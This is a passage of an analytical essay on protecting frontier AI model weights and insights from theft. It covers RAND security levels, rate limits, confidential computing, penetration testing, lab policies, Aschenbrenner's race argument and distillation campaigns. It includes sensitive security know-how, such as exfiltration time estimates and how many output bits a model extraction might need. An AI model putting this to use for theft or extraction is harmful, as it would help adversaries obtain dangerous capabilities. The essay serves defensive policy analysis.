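| 1 gigabyte a month, 50 accounts | 20 months | 5 months |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |

With 50 accounts, a thief could extract the weights in months under the looser limit. SL3 isn't meant to stop a thief who controls all 50 accounts unnoticed, but the example shows why a lab also has to limit the total across accounts. At SL4, the authors want hardware to limit the data leaving a protected site each year to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 per cent.

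A popular product probably couldn't operate under that limit. Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT was writing at least 100 billion bits a day. At that rate, a site with a one-terabyte model would use up its yearly 5 per cent in four days. This may explain why the experts argued so heatedly about rate limits, which some called incredibly useful and others called both ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. The limits suit a researcher who wants a few numbers back, but not a service with millions of users. For such services, Nevo and his colleagues recommended developing sealed devices that can run a model but can't output its weights, though they knew of none that existed.

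### Confidential computing and its limits

Ordinary encryption protects weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing, one of the SL4 measures, also protects them while the model runs, because a secure enclave holds the key and runs only approved code. The experts RAND interviewed were unusually united in favour of it, and Nevo expects it to slow models down only slightly once the hardware is ready.

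He also warns against treating confidential computing as a complete solution. It doesn't stop misuse through the normal interface or distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers. It offers little protection against sophisticated physical attacks or tampering in the hardware supply chain, and the lab still has to trust whoever approves the code. The first graphics chip to support it, Nvidia's H100, wasn't designed to resist physical attacks. A white paper on the technique from Anthropic and Irregular, Lahav's company, also presents it as one part of a system for securing weights.

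### Paying people to break in

Nobody can prove from first principles that a complex system is secure, so Nevo wants skilled outsiders to try to steal the weights. Testers can't match a state's budget, but a lab can partly make up for this by giving them advantages. They might start with an employee's password and a description of the defences, plus a few cards that each let them declare one obstacle beaten, as if they had a zero-day for it.

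If the testers succeed, the lab can't dismiss the result by saying that a real attacker would have had no cards, because the cards stand for things a state is likely to have. Nevo would also keep the test secret from the lab's security staff and tie the testers' pay to their success, including at staying hidden. If a company wants the public or the government to believe the result, the testers have to come from outside it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also proposes quarterly exercises led by the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command. Those agencies could at least imitate methods that commercial testers can't.

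### What security does to research

These security measures slow people down. Many existing research tools, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally, need full access to the weights and so don't meet SL3. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access wait at least 24 hours so that several people have time to object. Nevo and his RAND coauthors also think that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review at that level, so the lab would have to put great effort into securing them or build its own. At SL5, staff would leave a broken system offline rather than relax a security rule to repair it.

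Restricting access to weights would hinder some research, including safety research. Nevo mentions a contested claim that some work on the inner workings of models requires free access to large parts of the weights. His solution is a secure room where researchers can do as they like but can't take the data out.

Nobody has published a good estimate of the total cost. In the 2025 talk with Nevo, Lahav said that labs were worried about the cost of SL3, SL4 and SL5, and that his team had done only preliminary analysis of the trade-off with productivity. Nevo argues that developing the security tools needn't slow AI progress. He is probably right, but using them would slow it.

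### What companies and California have promised

Several labs have written policies that link security to what their models can do. Anthropic's old policy required certain safeguards at each capability level, and the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains. Anthropic dropped this arrangement in February 2026, arguing that a developer who pauses alone may let less careful competitors take the lead. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates what the whole industry should do from what the company plans to do.

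| When a model can... | Anthropic's recommendation to all developers | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its ASL-3 safeguards |
| replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Security roughly at SL4 | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
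| automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Security roughly at SL4 | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical AI development |

The recommendations follow Nevo's rule closely, but Anthropic says it can't commit to them unless others do the same. They may also be too weak for the most capable models. For models that automate research, Anthropic wants developers to show that theft wouldn't help anyone cause a catastrophe, even groups backed by "top-tier states", and suggests that SL4 would probably be enough. But stealing a model that could automate weapons research would surely be a top priority for a state, and on RAND's scale only SL5 is meant to stop such a state's top-priority operations.

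On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models. Its own recommendation therefore already points to SL4, a level above its reported rating.

When Nevo wrote his essay in 2025, Google DeepMind's framework had a lower security target, SL2, for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Nevo objected that SL2 doesn't stop criminal syndicates or insiders. He also criticised OpenAI for promising no concrete security measures at a comparable level of danger.

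California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these voluntary documents mandatory. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they secure the weights of unreleased models. Anthropic handles its obligations under the law in documents separate from its scaling policy. The law sets no minimum security level for a given capability, so a company could meet the framework requirement by publishing a plan for SL2 and carrying it out.

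## Weight theft and the US–China competition

Nevo has said fairly little about rivalry between countries. He told Rodriguez and Harris that a stolen model might give a state "years of advantage", but that he worried more about someone using it to do something terrible. On stage in 2025, Nevo named SL5 as the level a lab would need to defend against China, but it was Lahav who argued that AI had become a national security issue.

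The time a theft would save depends on how far behind the thief is. A country with no frontier lab could gain years. China would probably gain less at first, because its best open-weight models are only months behind the best American models on sale. American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap is larger, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

The best-known argument that theft could decide the competition comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the series brought the idea of a government "Manhattan Project" for AI into the mainstream. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has since formally recommended such a project.

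### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly what people can, and soon afterwards superintelligence, which far exceeds them. His security chapter is *Lock Down the Labs*. Together with the two chapters that support it, the argument runs like this:

1. Whoever gets superintelligence first will have a decisive military advantage.
2. China can compete if it builds enough computing power and steals American know-how.
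3. American labs can't stop China from stealing either their weights or their algorithmic insights.
4. The US needs a healthy lead to protect itself and to have time to make superintelligence safe.
5. Sufficient security takes years to build, and against an all-out Chinese effort it takes the government.
6. So the labs must lock down now.

The first premise is the most speculative. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it lost 292 people while killing 20,000 to 50,000. The comparison works only if AI compresses decades of military research into a few years and factories turn the results into weapons just as fast, and Nevo's argument doesn't depend on either assumption.

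In support of the second premise, Aschenbrenner points out that China can already make chips of the generation before Nvidia's H100, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. In a decade it has also added about as much electricity capacity as the US has in total. He most fears that China will steal a model that can do AI research by itself, just before such models start improving AI very quickly. If China had enough chips, it could then run its own copies and catch up at once. This scenario is less remote than it was in 2024, since Anthropic now expects its own models to speed up research enough to meet the company's threshold.

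Aschenbrenner wrote that labs could barely defend themselves against "scriptkiddies", amateurs who run other people's hacking tools. His evidence was that Google DeepMind had placed itself at level 0 of its own five-level scale, which he matched to RAND's SL1 to SL5. He called RAND's study the best public resource on the subject, and his list of requirements for top security shares much with it, including isolated data centres and close scrutiny of hardware suppliers.

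He probably exaggerated. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, estimated a year later that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described this as a personal judgement, but it fits the ratings reported in December 2026. A lab at that level can stop amateurs, but Aschenbrenner and Nevo agree that it still can't stop China.

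Some people think China has already infiltrated the frontier AI labs. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls all of them "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party), and Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China downloads the labs' research and code every night. But even having a spy in every lab wouldn't necessarily mean that China has the weights.

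The claim that only a government can provide enough security rests partly on the opinion of an unnamed expert, who told Aschenbrenner that if China made stealing the weights its first priority, it would probably still succeed against an all-out private security effort. The expert said that reducing the chance of theft below 10% would take more or less a government project. Nevo and his RAND co-authors also expected labs to need help from the national security community at SL5, but they gave no probabilities.

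### Insights or weights first?

Aschenbrenner wants the labs to protect algorithmic insights first. He thought GPT-4's weights were worth little to China without the methods used to train the model, whereas the insights of 2024 would be used to build AGI. He predicted that labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that stealing them could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times the computing power.

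Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a complete theft of American methods is worth ten times the computing power only if Chinese labs are more than two years behind in methods, and 100 times only if they are almost four and a half years behind. If they are eight months behind, it is worth twice the computing power. That is still a lot of money, but less than the threefold rise in computing costs that Aschenbrenner attributes to US export controls on chips.

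Aschenbrenner was concerned with individual breakthroughs, which an average can hide. He hoped to deny China the advances that would come after simply training bigger models on more text, such as new uses of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. But in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A lab could therefore have revealed the idea by selling the product, even if it had kept every document secret.

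Their RAND study has six authors, with Nevo listed last, and draws on 20 experts. It extends the earlier scale from weights to insights and lists 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them from the 2024 report. The experts rated spying through people and exploiting defenders' careless habits as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, who can, for example, overhear a conversation at a party.

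Model weights are easier to protect than algorithmic insights, in large part because they are so much bigger. At Nevo's suggested limit of 100 bits a second, copying the weights out would take centuries, but a page of notes would take four minutes. RAND researchers also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism behind modern language models, for example, is simple enough to leak in a phone call.

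Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means letting each employee learn only what their work requires. At the fourth level for insights, labs would review what staff publish and restrict their foreign travel. At the fifth, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff might live on site. Compartmentalisation is hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas, and the experts disagreed about whether the protection would be worth the disruption.

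Aschenbrenner is more hopeful. He thinks only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, and he notes that trading firms keep secrets that someone could give away in an hour's conversation. But those firms mostly have to worry about competitors, not foreign intelligence services. According to the RAND paper, many techniques also have to reach a wide range of engineers before anyone can use them.

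RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* takes no position on which insights a lab should keep secret, and says a lab might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and only level 2 on insights. This is nearly the reverse of Aschenbrenner's order of priorities. But weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a lab that protects its insights has to secure its weights as well.

### How far Nevo and Aschenbrenner agree

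Aschenbrenner recommends the RAND report without naming Nevo, and Nevo doesn't mention Aschenbrenner in the 2025 talk, so this comparison is based on what each has said separately.

| | Nevo | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Mainly misuse, with strategic advantage second | Military dominance, and time to make AI safe |
| What to protect first | Weights, which are valuable and comparatively easy to guard | Insights immediately, while preparing to protect the weights of AGI |
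| Who should act | Labs, with a White House programme to make SL5 possible | Labs now, then a government-led project by 2027 or 2028 |
| Whether the US must win a race | Doesn't argue for it | Yes |

Nevo and Aschenbrenner differ most on the government's role. Nevo wants the government to own secure facilities and run them with companies. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the government to end up in charge of building superintelligence. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He says this is mainly a prediction, though he also calls it the only sane option. As of December 2026, the labs are still separate companies.

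Nevo's case rests mainly on misuse, so someone who rejects the race with China can still accept his programme. In *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, Richard Hanania similarly calls some of Aschenbrenner's proposals for better lab security "low hanging fruit" while questioning his broader argument.

### Copying a model without stealing it

Aschenbrenner's security chapter doesn't discuss distillation. To distil a strong model, a company sends it many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to answer the same way. The copy has different weights but some of the same abilities. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

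In 2024, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that people often dismiss distillation because the copy is usually worse than the original. He thought this was broadly reasonable but cautioned against overconfidence, since training on another model's answers sometimes improves results. A company that distils also saves on data and know-how, even when it saves little computing power.

Nevo distinguished distillation from model extraction, which means working out a model's actual weights from its answers. Researchers have recovered one layer of some OpenAI models this way, but he knew of no case where anyone had extracted a whole frontier model. Some experts thought doing so would be trivial, while others thought it was mathematically impossible because a few billion bits of answers can't determine 10 trillion bits of weights.

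Nevo replied that a thief may not need all 10 trillion. A rougher copy takes a quarter of the bits, and some models are made up of eight specialist parts, one of which may be enough. Together, these reductions leave about 310 billion. At 2024 volumes, someone secretly receiving a tenth of ChatGPT's output would collect that much in about a month. Nevo thus answers the claim that the theft is impossible, but he doesn't provide a working method.

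In February 2025 Nevo told an audience that OpenAI had just accused DeepSeek of using distillation to build its famous model. He cited this as one of the warnings that labs had not sufficiently addressed.

In September 2026, the US government made a much broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Resellers helped the companies get around regional restrictions. Stan (2026) reported the accusations on 9 September in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

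The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement". The evidence they give for this is mixed. They say Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then one of the strongest American models. But they also say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data it took between late 2024 and mid-2025, and they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. Those models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The dates as printed don't fit, though later updates to DeepSeek's models might account for some of the discrepancy.

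The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note a larger omission, that the figure covers only the final training run. Analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. DeepSeek evidently did a great deal of its own work as well as using distilled data.

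| | Stolen weights | Stolen insights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other side gets | The model itself | A better way to build models | An imitation of the answers it collected |
| What it still needs | Computers to run the model | Chips, data and engineers | A model of its own to train |
| Can it reach unreleased models? | Yes | Yes | Not through a public product |

Distillation makes weight theft much less necessary for a company that wants a competitive product. At the 2024 price of $5 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens cost $50,000. Even at ten times that price, they would cost $500,000, a tiny fraction of the billion dollars a state might spend on a top-priority theft.

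But a distiller learns only from the answers it can get. If the original model refuses to discuss weapons, the copy doesn't learn about them from it, whereas someone with the weights can train the refusals away. Outsiders also can't question the models that matter most to Aschenbrenner, which are the ones a lab uses for its own research before it sells them. The agencies advise labs to watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers. If these measures make distillation less useful, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

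### Does talk of a race make things worse?

Aschenbrenner presents the race as a fact that Americans have to face. In the July 2024 essay *Against Aschenbrenner*, a writer using the name GideonF replies that such talk helps create the danger it describes. The essay draws on the work of Nathan Sears, who argued that countries failed to deal with several threats to humanity in the twentieth century because they treated those threats as matters of national security.

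Aschenbrenner's own argument gives this objection some support. He calls it a "saving grace" that China's leaders probably don't yet take AGI seriously enough to make their most extreme efforts to steal it. But when he argues in an influential series of essays that AGI will decide the next world war, he is telling Beijing as well as Washington.

*Please Don't Win the AI Race* lists greater secrecy and information security among America's steps towards a dangerous race, alongside preparations for an AI-powered military. Including security seems only partly right. Protecting model weights doesn't threaten anyone the way a weapon does, although a rival may reasonably wonder what the owner plans to do with them.

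Secrecy could also concentrate power at home. Aschenbrenner worries that the head of a private lab could use superintelligence to overthrow the US government, so he proposes putting the technology under that government, with its courts, its laws and its officers who refuse illegal orders. But those checks depend on people finding out what is happening, and a few hundred researchers at a sealed site could hide a great deal. Whistleblower protections, which the RAND study of insights recommends from its second level upwards, would help.

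This objection is stronger against keeping methods secret than against securing weights, because a lab can guard its weights closely and still publish what the model can do or let outsiders test it.

Another objection is that theft hardly matters if China soon has equally good models of its own. Thiergart replied in 2025 that parity would give each country more reason to sabotage the other's systems, and that other states might still want to steal the weights. The risk of sabotage is a good reason to protect data centres, but it doesn't show that the weights need to stay secret. The risk of theft by other states does show this, unless China has published an equally good model.

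### Security for people who want to slow down

Security also matters to people who don't want a race. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead lets a country "cash in" some of its time for safety, for example by delaying its next model for six months. American labs with a one-year lead could pause for six months to test a dangerous model and still be six months ahead, as long as their security holds. But if China copies the weights on the first day of the pause and keeps working at the same speed, it will be six months ahead of them when the pause ends. A lab that expects this has a strong reason not to pause.

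Security uses up some of the lead too. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a measure that slows research by 10 per cent, and he thinks accepting this is clearly better for the country than having everything stolen. Over two years, the slowdown would take about 2.4 months off the lead. If the lead is two years and the chance of losing all of it to theft is 50 per cent, the measure has to cut that chance below 44 per cent to increase the expected lead. If the lead is only eight months, it has to cut the chance below about 29 per cent. His case is therefore weaker if China is close behind. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* adds that state-proof security would also slow safety research a lot, so some of the time it protects would be taken up by the same safety work taking longer.

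Aschenbrenner calls hopes for an early safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could gain too much by breaking it. He would offer China a deal only once the US was clearly going to win, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI. People who want an agreement sooner also need secure weights, since a treaty that limits what each country trains is much less useful if a third country can steal the result. They also need some openness, because each side must be able to check that the other has stopped.

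Neither a treaty nor a lead guarantees that a government will develop AI cautiously. If it believes a few months could decide a war, it will find it hard to slow down, even if no one can steal its weights.
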